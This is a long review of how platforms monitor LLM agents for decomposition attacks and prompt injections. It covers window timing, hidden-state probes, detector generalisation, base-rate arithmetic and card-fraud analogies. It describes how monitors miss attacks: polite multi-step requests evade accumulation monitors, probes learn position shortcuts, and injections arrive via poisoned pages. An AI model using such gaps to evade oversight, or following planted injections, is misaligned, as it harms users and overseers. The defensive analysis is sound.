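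On decomposition attacks, even the best monitor places its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the errors are early flags, and with thresholds fixed in advance, at most 3 percent of harmful transcripts get their first flag too late. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of the early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or looking for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, which means the label was placed too late, and one was a clear mistake.

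A platform would probably want to know about a phishing campaign while it is still being drafted, so the window score understates these monitors' performance. But flagging preparation has a drawback that the 10 percent limit may not capture, because the harmless transcripts are ordinary multi-step tasks and probably include few borderline ones. Transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step provide some evidence of this drawback. Monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of them on most models. The monitor that judges intent usually flagged more than 80 percent and often gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or 9, apparently because it treated the agent's stated concern as proof of the user's intent.

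The window scores in the table are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold after seeing the test data. They also tried setting the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, and repeated this with 500 random splits. The monitor that reads everything and judges the current action then fell from 43 to 26 percent on average, below the monitor that reads a single message, which stayed at 33 percent. Detection rates hardly changed. A strict threshold delays the first flag until the agent does something worse, so the timing of that flag depends heavily on a setting that a platform has to choose in advance.

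A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on a quarter of the transcripts, had an AUC of about 0.95 on decomposition attacks. But a threshold of 9 flagged about 14 percent of harmless transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55 percent of attacks, and there was no threshold in between. If the limit on false positives is 2 percent instead of 10, the first three monitors in the table have a usable threshold in only one of their six combinations of monitor and attack type.

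*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up scores for separate turns instead of reading the conversation as a whole. The monitor used CUSUM, a statistical method that accumulates small signs of change and raises an alarm when the total gets high enough. Of the 6,000 conversations in the test, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, meaning that the user got the model to break its safety rules. The monitor flagged 12.1 percent of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1 percent of the other conversations, so an alarm was slightly more likely when no attack had succeeded. If every request in a decomposition attack looks polite, this kind of monitor has no signs of change to add up.

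### Two messages in which to stop an injection

In the decomposition transcripts, the harm window has a median length of 10 messages and can reach 60. In the injection transcripts, the median is two messages and the maximum is three. The agent typically says what it is about to do and then makes the tool call.

This rules out many ways of running a monitor. A person working through a queue of alerts will see the relevant one minutes or hours after the email was sent. A monitor that checks every fifth message will usually miss the window, and one that runs alongside the agent without holding up its tool calls may finish scoring too late. To prevent the harm, software has to hold the call, score it, and then block it or ask the user, as in the design by Yu and colleagues. Each false alarm then interrupts someone's work instead of adding an alert to a reviewer's queue, so the platform can tolerate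 fewer false alarms.

Defenders could try to gain time by flagging hostile text when it arrives. Pramod and colleagues tested this by widening the window to include the message that carries the injection. For monitors that judge only the incoming text and had a usable threshold, the window score rose from zero to only 5–8 percent, because most of their flags came before any hostile text appeared.

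A separate check just before the agent acts looks more promising. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models both as agents reading web pages and as detectors of injections in those pages. In 74 percent of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked separately. Evidently, a model can miss or ignore an injection while working on a task even if it can detect that injection in a separate check.

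### Probes that learn the position of the attack

Asking a second language model about every tool result is slow and expensive, so some companies run a cheaper filter first. One such filter, a linear probe, uses the agent's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads to represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the agent's model computes the hidden states anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

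Kale and Vishwanath examined how researchers usually test these probes. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. To see how much this matters, they built a classifier from seven numbers, four describing position and three describing length, without using the hidden states or the wording. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

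They then compared each attack with other versions of the same moment:

- the attacker's request in plain text, without the usual formatting
- a "clean twin", which is the same point in the same task without the injection
- a look-alike, which puts a harmless notice into the attack's formatting
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop

A good probe should flag only the plain-text attack. The standard probes flagged nearly everything.

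To correct this, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from conversations without an attack to the training data as harmless examples, and plain-text attacks as hostile ones. Position and formatting then no longer revealed whether an example was hostile. For each kind of case, the table shows the share that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six open models. "Known" applications are those included in the probe's training data.

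| Case | Right answer | Known applications, standard | Known applications, corrected | New applications, standard | New applications, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | Flag | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | Pass | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | Pass | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | Pass | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The corrected probes also use a slightly different classifier, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms. When trained on the old data, the new classifier still flagged 59 percent of clean twins and 95 percent of look-alikes in known applications.

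In known applications, the correction has almost no downside and saves a lot of checking. Suppose 1 percent of tool outputs carry an attack and each flag triggers a follow-up check that takes one second. For every million outputs, the standard probe would trigger about 315,000 follow-up checks, which take 88 hours, while the corrected probe would trigger 74,000, which take 21 hours.

In new applications, the corrected probes miss many more plain-text attacks, though how many more depends on the threshold. At the default threshold, which flagged 1 percent of normal outputs in the training applications, the corrected probes catch 82 percent of the attacks that fooled the agent and the standard ones catch 80 percent. If a platform instead sets the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the corrected probes catch 74 percent and the standard ones 87 percent. Most clean twins score below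 this stricter threshold anyway, so the shortcut causes fewer false alarms. A team that can tune the threshold on its own traffic therefore has less reason to adopt the correction than the false alarms at the default threshold suggest.

### A near-perfect score on generated data

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports much better results. Its detector reads the log of an agent's tool calls, decides whether an injection took over the agent, and labels every step. On 1,722 test logs, it caught 763 of 775 attacks and found the exact step where the injection entered in 98.7 percent of them. It flagged 1.5 percent of ordinary logs, 2.9 percent of harmless logs written to look suspicious, and none of the 218 logs in which the agent resisted an injection.

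Pinjari and Saint-Germain took several precautions, including using different task templates for the training and test data and running the final test only once. But a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the logs, and each log belongs to an invented world with its own user, employer and contacts. Logs from the same world tend to have the same label. A lookup table based only on which world a log comes from classifies 86.9 percent of the test logs correctly, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "no attack". The detector's input includes the names and addresses in each log, so it could also be using the world to predict the label.

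That clue cannot explain how the detector finds the right step within a log, so the detector has probably learned something about how hijacked agents behave. But the step labels are little evidence of how well it would work in live monitoring. The logs have only 3 to 11 steps, and the detector reads the whole log before it labels any of them. It can therefore use what an agent did at step 6 to recognise an injection at step 3, while a monitor that has to decide at step 4 would not have that information.

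### What a test has to hold out

Detectors are usually tested on examples held back from training, but these often resemble the training data so closely that the score means little. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It compares fifteen published injection detectors, most of them small classifiers that screen one tool output at a time, on AgentDojo, BIPIA (injections in emails, tables and code answers) and τ-bench (simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline). The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

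| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |

PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These don't contain the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test attacks come from the same source and are embedded in the same kinds of text. When Liu added the attacks from BIPIA's training half to the test, PIGuard's detection rate rose from 95 to 98 percent, so training on the exact attacks helped little.

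PIGuard's training data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52 percent of these sentences and 56 percent of the ones that weren't in its training data. The detectors seem to learn how one kind of input looks with and without an attack, which helps little when the kind of input changes. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on structured tool outputs, did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between the attacks in its training data and those in any of the three tests.

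The format of a single page affects detection. In *BrowseSafe++*, recall fell by 14 to 16 points when the detectors read a page as Markdown, a simple text format, even though the full injection was still there.

For a score to predict performance in use, then, the test needs to keep several things out of the training data:

- whole attack families, not just individual attacks
- the application, including its tools and the format of their outputs
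- the model or templates that generated the conversations
- recurring names, addresses and attacker accounts

The harmless test cases should match the attacks in position, length and formatting, and the threshold should come from separate harmless traffic. None of the tests described so far meets all of these conditions.

A detector's false-positive rate is easier to predict than its detection rate. Liu found that detectors' ranking by false-positive rate on AgentDojo was a fairly good guide to their ranking on τ-bench, while their detection-rate rankings on the two benchmarks were not significantly correlated. A platform can also measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic without waiting for an attack.

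### Results from production traffic

Few published results come from real traffic at false-positive rates of 0.1 percent or lower, and the clearest one concerns a different threat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that stops users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange between user and model, and suspicious ones go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. When run on production traffic in shadow mode, recording flags without acting on them, the system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. Even if every flag was a false alarm, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05 percent.

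The flag rate doesn't show how many real attacks got through. Evidence on missed attacks comes from testers Anthropic recruited to break the system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, none of them found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

An earlier stage of the project compared a design that judged prompts and replies separately with one that judged each reply together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the first and two in 226,000 against the second. The lower rate is consistent with the idea that context helps, but the difference could easily be chance, because at the first design's rate testers would have found only about four weaknesses in the second.

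The false-positive rate may be higher for injections, because agents constantly read instructions written for someone else, while ordinary users seldom discuss how to make nerve agents. On harmless web pages, *BrowseSafe++* reports false-positive rates of 3.8 to 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.4 to 7.4 percent for a small detector trained for the purpose.

Some detectors do better on simulated tool outputs. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the 1,872 harmless outputs that Liu collected from AgentDojo and τ-bench. With a threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, it caught about 61 percent of the injections in each. But 1,872 outputs are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1 percent. Even if the outputs were independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.16 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms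 on them. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

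## Rare attacks and the number of false alarms

A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent can be too high when attacks are rare. At that rate, a monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations it checks. A large platform has millions of these conversations, so the false alarms can far outnumber the attacks.

### Precision and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain a manipulation attempt. Write π for the base rate, r for the monitor's detection rate, f for its false-positive rate and N for the number of conversations. Then Nπ conversations contain an attack, and the monitor flags Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

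precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. It is often easier to work with the odds:

real alerts / false alerts = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The odds that an alert is real are π / (1 − π) times r / f, where π is the share of conversations that contain an attack, r is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. The first fraction depends only on the traffic, and the second depends only on the monitor. If one conversation in 100,000 contains an attack, r has to be about 100,000 times as large as f before real alerts are as common as false ones. Raising r from 50 to 100 percent only doubles the odds, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering f.

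Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a site with a few dozen computers, which together write a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day each leave traces in about ten records, so π is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches every hostile record, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70 percent of hostile records lowers the share of real alarms slightly, to 58 percent. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead lowers it to about 2 percent. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what such a detector can do.

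The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Two real alarms among a hundred would be acceptable if somebody carefully checked all of them. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. This part of the argument is weaker for agent platforms than it was for computer networks in 2000, since a second model can check alerts without getting tired. The arithmetic still applies to the alerts that the second model passes on.

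Axelsson then compared published detectors with the required rate. Some that matched the signatures of known attacks came close. The anomaly detectors raised at least ten times too many false alarms.

### How common injections are on the web

The best public evidence on how often injections occur comes from web pages. Khodayari and colleagues estimated the rate from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of 1.2 billion pages, 9,676 contained a confirmed injection, or about one in 124,000. Their full collection has 11,722 pages, but some came from searching two other services for suspicious phrases. Dividing the full total by 1.2 billion therefore slightly overstates the rate, at about one in 100,000.

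Most of these injections would do little damage. More than half of the 15,387 in the full collection try to make the model produce junk, such as random numbers. Only 157 try to make an agent run a harmful command, and 13 try to extract data. If Common Crawl contains the same mix, roughly one in ten million of its pages has an injection of either of those two kinds. But the search looked for known phrases and missed injections with original wording, so the true rates are higher by an unknown amount.

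Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of the same archive, which adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. Most of the pages that matched simple patterns were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts explaining prompt injection. The malicious injections were mostly crude and looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Their number rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise could be chance. If the rise continued at that pace, malicious injections would roughly triple every year and become a hundred times as common in about four years.

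### Why conversations differ from pages

An agent that opened 20 random pages from Common Crawl in one conversation would have about a 1 in 6,200 chance of meeting an injection. But agents find pages through links and search results, which can make the risk much lower or much higher. Well-known sites may rarely carry injections, whereas the attacker behind the fake Python manual filled it with keywords so that agents with a particular problem would find it. The number of agents exposed also depends on traffic, so one hostile comment on a busy page could reach more of them than injections on many pages that get few visits.

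Attacks can also reach an agent by routes other than web pages. Common Crawl contains no private email or documents and little social media, so it cannot show how often an agent that reads job applications or invoices encounters hostile text. It also cannot show how often users attack an agent directly, which may be far more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8 percent. This figure comes from the share of user queries that are malicious, described in the paper as only a rough stand-in for the share of conversations in which a model misbehaves.

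The base rate also depends on whether the monitor should flag every attempt or only those that succeed. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models followed at most 8 percent of the injections when given the page as plain text, and between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure. If about 1 percent of injections succeed, the agent that opens 20 random pages is hijacked in roughly one conversation in 600,000.

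Plausible base rates therefore range from several in a hundred for hostile requests by users to around one in a million for successful hijacks through ordinary web pages. They can also change within a day if an attacker poisons a page that many agents use.

### Card fraud is rare, but less rare

Banks know their base rate much better. In 2024, 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. That is 0.015 percent, or one in 6,500. By value, the rate was 0.033 percent. In Britain, card fraud came to £594.9 million in 2025, or 0.057 percent of card spending, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

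Fraud is much more common in remote payments, such as online purchases, than in payments made in person. In the European data, 0.068 percent of remote payments were fraudulent, or about one in 1,500, compared with 0.003 percent of in-person payments.

These figures count only fraud that got past the banks' defences. British banks also stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, more than twice as much as they lost, so the total value of attempted fraud was about three times that of successful fraud. If the same ratio holds for the number of frauds across Europe, roughly one in 500 online payments that a bank screens is a fraud attempt. An agent monitor with the same detection rate and a base rate of one in 100,000 would need a false-positive rate about 200 times lower to match the bank's precision.

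### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose a platform handles ten million conversations a day and its monitor detects 90 percent of attacks. The table shows a day's alerts for two assumed base rates, one attack in 100,000 conversations (100 attacks a day) and one in 1,000 (10,000 attacks a day).

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
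| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | Nearly 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 9 in 10 |

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, 100,000 alerts take about 3,300 hours. The platform would have to employ more than 400 full-time reviewers to find 90 attacks a day.

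The number of false alerts barely changes with the base rate, but precision changes a lot. A monitor's precision can therefore improve just because attackers have become more active, so a platform can't tell from precision alone whether its monitor is getting better or worse.

The false-positive rates in the table are for whole conversations. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per turn could flag up to 1 percent of harmless ten-turn conversations, though probably fewer, because suspicious-looking turns often follow one another.

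Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic. A conversation monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent would raise 5,000 false alerts a day on this platform. About one alert in 57 would be real if there were 100 attacks a day, and nearly two in three if there were 10,000.

Showing that a monitor reaches the lowest false-alarm rates in the table takes a lot of data. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on about 1,000 chats from the public ShareGPT collection, after removing chats with known unsafe keywords. One detector flagged all 120 chats in an early sample when it used a threshold carried over from another dataset, but none of the 1,000 with a new threshold. Zero false alarms in 1,000 chats rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 0.3 percent, and a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30,000 false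 alerts a day on this platform. Ruling out rates above 0.0009 percent would take about 330,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

### What published results mean at realistic base rates

Researchers usually test detectors on data with a much higher share of attacks than real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the total, and no evaluation varied this share.

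The odds formula converts such results to other base rates. For example, the detector by Yu and colleagues had a precision of 0.90, so the odds that an alert was real were 9 to 1. If half of the partial conversations in that test belonged to attacks, as half of the complete conversations did, the odds before an alert were even, and r / f is 9. Since the detection rate on partial conversations was 66 percent, the false-positive rate must then have been about 7 percent.

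At a base rate of one in 100,000, the odds become 9 to 99,999, so about one alert in 11,000 is real. Changing the assumed share of partial conversations that come from attacks would change this result, but not enough to make the detector usable. If the share were 60 percent, perhaps because attacks had more turns, r / f would be 6 and about one alert in 17,000 would be real.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector that combines the most suspicious turn in a conversation with signs that build up over several turns. In a test where 588 of 10,654 conversations (5.5 percent) were attacks, the detector had a precision of 81.5 percent. The paper calls its list of patterns specific enough for production use. On a platform with ten million conversations a day, the detector's false-positive rate of 1.2 percent would produce 120,000 false alerts daily.

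Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors, mainly on 12,536 generated records of agents at work. One was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. Its inputs were the tools an agent called and ten features of the agent's behaviour. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt from Meta with which a language model judges whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. The AlignmentCheck figures below come from AgentDojo, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model.

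| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alerts at 1 in 1,000 | Real alerts at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 66% | About 7% | 1 in 112 | 1 in 11,000 |
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 91% | 1.2% | 1 in 14 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Logistic regression, Abbasi and colleagues | 77% | 19% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 |
| AlignmentCheck, Abbasi and colleagues | 88% | 3.8% | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4,300 |

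The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different attacks and different units. The false-positive rate for AlignmentCheck comes from only 392 harmless records. On the generated records, AlignmentCheck with the same model had a false-positive rate of 31 percent.

The conversion assumes that the platform's harmless conversations are as easy to judge as those in the test. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless records but 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless records that are difficult to tell from attacks. When 2 percent of all records were attacks, its precision was 11.7 percent if the harmless records were all ordinary and 3.9 percent if they were all hard negatives.

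The study also found that detectors with similar AUCs can differ greatly in precision. A neural network that read the order of the tool calls had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the logistic regression. At an attack rate of 2 percent, the neural network's precision was 24 percent and the logistic regression's was 8 percent. Some of the gain came from an effectively stricter threshold, since the neural network caught 68 percent of attacks and the logistic regression caught 77 percent.

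Some detectors of single injections lose most of their ability to catch attacks when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several detectors, including a general language model and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, on a mixture of public datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, they caught between 0.9 and 12.5 percent of attacks. On the platform described above, even the best would raise about 12 real alerts a day among 100,000 false ones. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), on a test set with hard negatives, a detector from the open-source toolkit LLM Guard caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and 0.3 percent of them at a rate of 5 percent.

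Better detectors also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated the precision of a fine-tuned language classifier at its chosen threshold. When 10 percent of inputs are injections, 89 percent of the classifier's alerts are real. This falls to 43 percent when 1 percent of inputs are injections and to 7 percent when 0.1 percent are.

### Narrowing the search and checking in stages

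A platform can raise the base rate by screening only the conversations where attacks are most likely. A bank gains a lot by concentrating on remote payments, which make up only 18 percent of European card payments by number but around 83 percent of the fraud. For agents, the obvious conversations to screen are those in which the agent has read outside content and then tries to send, pay or delete something. Suppose 5 percent of conversations meet this condition and contain all 100 of the daily attacks. The base rate among them is then one in 5,000, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces 500 false alerts a day instead of 10,000.

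The real gain would be smaller. Monitors react to the same risky actions, so many of the 10,000 false alerts would probably come from that 5 percent anyway. The rule also misses attacks that cause harm only through text, such as a false statement in a summary.

A filter that uses little compute can select which of the remaining conversations a stronger model should check. In the earlier example of ten million conversations with 100 attacks, if the filter catches 95 attacks and flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, the stronger model would check about 100,000 conversations. If that model recognises 95 percent of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, the platform would get about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones. It could also use about a hundred times as much compute on each check as it could if the stronger model checked every conversation.

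The 0.1 percent figure may be too low, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first and may fool the stronger model for the same reasons. If the stronger model wrongly flags 5 percent of them, it produces 5,000 false alerts, and fewer than 2 percent of all alerts are real. The second stage therefore helps most if it relies on different evidence from the first. For instance, the first stage might look for suspicious wording in web pages, while the second reads only the user's request and the agent's actions, as AlignmentCheck does.

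Google scanned the web in three stages. Pattern matching selected candidate pages, the Gemini model judged whether the suspicious text was out of place, and people reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues searched the 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl for phrases and checked the matches manually. Of the 20,350 pages their search picked out, 9,676 contained a real injection. The other 10,674 were false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.0009 percent. This happens to be the rate the ten-million-conversation example needs for even odds.

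A plain list of phrases can achieve a very low false-positive rate, much as Axelsson found for attack signatures. But nobody knows what share of injections the list caught, and an attacker can avoid it by rewording. The phrases would also appear more often in conversations with agents than on random web pages, because people ask agents to write code, summarise security articles and explain attacks. A phrase list is useful for catching careless attackers with little computation, but it is a poor choice as the only first stage, because the attacks it misses never reach the later stages.

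### Ranking alerts to fit the reviewers

A platform can also set the number of alerts by how many its reviewers can read. If 20 people can each review 50 alerts a day, the monitor ranks all conversations by score and sends them the top 1,000. On the example platform, that is 0.01 percent of the traffic. This keeps the workload manageable, but the monitor then catches only the attacks that rank in that top 0.01 percent. Published tests provide little evidence of how many would. Pramod and colleagues mainly compared monitors at false-positive rates of up to 10 percent, which on this platform would mean up to a million false alerts a day.

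Ranking conversations by probability alone is wasteful when attacks differ in the damage they could do. A conversation with a 10 percent chance of a fraudulent $3 payment has an expected loss of 30 cents. Another with a 1 in 1,000 chance of redirecting a $50,000 invoice has an expected loss of $50, so a reviewer should read it first even though it is almost certainly harmless. But few monitors produce scores that a platform can treat as probabilities, especially for such rare events.

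Finding one attack can also be worth more than preventing the damage it would have done. If the alert leads a reviewer to a template that recurs in other conversations, the reviewer may uncover many attacks at once. Missing 70 of 100 attacks is much less serious if the 30 that reviewers see include at least one from each campaign.

### Asking the user instead of blocking

How many false alarms a platform can accept depends on what happens after an alert. Let p be the precision of an alert, L the loss from a successful attack, c the cost of interrupting a harmless conversation, and e the share of real attacks that the response stops. Responding is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

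p × e × L > (1 − p) × c

For a rough example, take L to be £158, the average loss per case of British card fraud in 2025 according to UK Finance. The other numbers are guesses. Suppose that wrongly blocking a task costs the user £2 in time and annoyance, and that blocking always stops an attack. Blocking is then worthwhile if at least one alert in 80 is real. Asking the user a short question might cost 2p in attention and stop only half of the attacks, because some users would approve the action without thinking. Asking is still worthwhile if at least one alert in about 4,000 is real.

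With a base rate of one in 100,000, a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about one alert in 1,100 is real. By this calculation, the platform should ask but not block. Blocking would become worthwhile once the false-positive rate fell to about 0.07 percent, when about one alert in 80 would be real. Yu and colleagues use two thresholds, one for restricting the agent and a higher one for blocking it, which is consistent with this reasoning.

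Asking users also spreads the work of checking among them. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a user who starts ten conversations a day gets an unnecessary question about once every ten days, while a central team would have to read 100,000 alerts a day.

European banks have used a similar response called strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof that the customer is making the payment. The EBA and ECB found lower fraud rates for card payments when banks applied it. The fraud rate was also about 17 times the domestic rate for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply, though foreign payments differ in other ways too.

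Under the European rules, the authentication code for a remote payment is valid only for the amount and recipient that the customer specified. A similar rule would suit agents well, with each confirmation request showing the exact recipient, amount or file, taken directly from the tool call. If a hijacked agent wrote the request itself, it could describe the action misleadingly.

Confirmation works less well when the attacker has already persuaded the person who must confirm. UK Finance reports that criminals trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes. It also distinguishes scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else from scams that rely on the victim's trust in the criminal. Warnings and checks of the recipient's name can expose a redirected payment, but they do little to stop someone who believes in a fraudulent investment. Losses from scams that rely on such trust rose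 by 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million.

Many hijacked actions resemble a redirected payment, because the user wanted something else and can see that the recipient is wrong. The false request to change a vendor's payment details is closer to the investment scam, because the user has read the request in the assistant's summary and may readily confirm it.

Frequent questions would weaken the response further. At the 7 percent false-positive rate of Yu and colleagues' detector, the user with ten conversations a day would get about five unnecessary questions a week, even if the monitor scored each conversation only once. Many people would probably start clicking "approve" without reading the questions.

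## Late and missing labels

When a user refuses a confirmation request or a reviewer closes an alert, the platform learns whether its monitor was right about that conversation. This verdict, either "attack" or "harmless", is the conversation's label. A platform needs labels to train a monitor, measure its precision and notice when it has stopped working.

In card fraud, investigators often label alerts the same day, but they label only a few. The other labels come later, when a customer disputes a payment or when a set period, such as a month, passes without a complaint and the bank assumes the payment was genuine. The time between a payment and its label is the label delay, which fraud researchers call verification latency.

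*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraudulent payments are usually labeled sooner than genuine ones, because a complaint can arrive at any time but a payment is assumed genuine only after a waiting period ends. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), confirming a suspected problem with a risk model can take six months or longer. Corporate fraud takes even longer to label. In the Chinese company data used by *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), regulators exposed only 30 percent of cases in the year they happened, and some took more than ten years. The researchers trusted a "no fraud" label only after eight years.

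Treating unlabeled accounts as honest also makes a detector look worse than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) followed up 20 accounts and found that the platform had deactivated all of them, many under fraud cases recorded later. Scoring the detector against the earlier list of known fraudsters would have counted correct alerts as false alarms.

### Fast labels for a few payments, slow labels for the rest

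Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, turned this arrangement into a model that can be run on past payments:

1. Each day, a classifier ranks all authorised payments by their estimated probability of fraud.
2. Investigators check the riskiest, up to a limit of 100 a day in most experiments, and label them at once.
3. After a fixed delay, usually seven days, the labels for all of that day's other payments arrive.
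4. The bank retrains the classifier every day on the labels it has.

Dal Pozzolo's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2015), has the fullest results. It uses 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders from three periods between September 2013 and May 2015. Between 0.19 and 0.26 percent were fraudulent. The first period had about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day, so 100 checks a day could reach at most a third of the frauds. The labels for the other frauds had to come from cardholders.

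Dal Pozzolo trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their probabilities. Pooling the labels to train a single classifier would give the investigators' checks little influence, because a week of checks yields only 700 labels, while 16 days of delayed labels cover more than two million payments. The table shows alert precision, the share of the 100 daily alerts that were frauds.

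| Labels used for training | 2013–14 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 days only, never updated | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Delayed labels | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 57% | 60% | 68% |
| Investigators' labels | 62% | 59% | 67% |
| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 70% | 69% | 75% |

Separating the labels instead of pooling them adds 7 to 13 percentage points. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, an earlier paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, reports a similar gain, with precision rising from 56 to 70 percent on the first period and from 56 to 66 percent on part of the second.

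The thesis also indicates how much the delay itself lowers alert precision. Dal Pozzolo trained an ideal classifier on the true labels of all payments from the last 15 days, which no bank could have. Its alert precision was 6 to 7 points higher than that of a classifier whose labels came 15 days late. The two separate classifiers combined still beat the ideal one by 8 to 12 points on alert precision, although the ideal one ranked the whole set of payments better. Investigators see only the top of the ranking, and a classifier trained on risky payments sorts those payments better.

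Raising the number of alerts labelled each day from 100 to 300 also increased the combined system's precision on its top 100 alerts by 5 to 6 points. Going from 300 to 500 added only 1 or 2 more.

### Streams with an artificial change

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how a sudden change in traffic affects the classifiers by joining a month of payments from 2013 to a month from 2014. The table shows average alert precision in the month before the join and the month after it.

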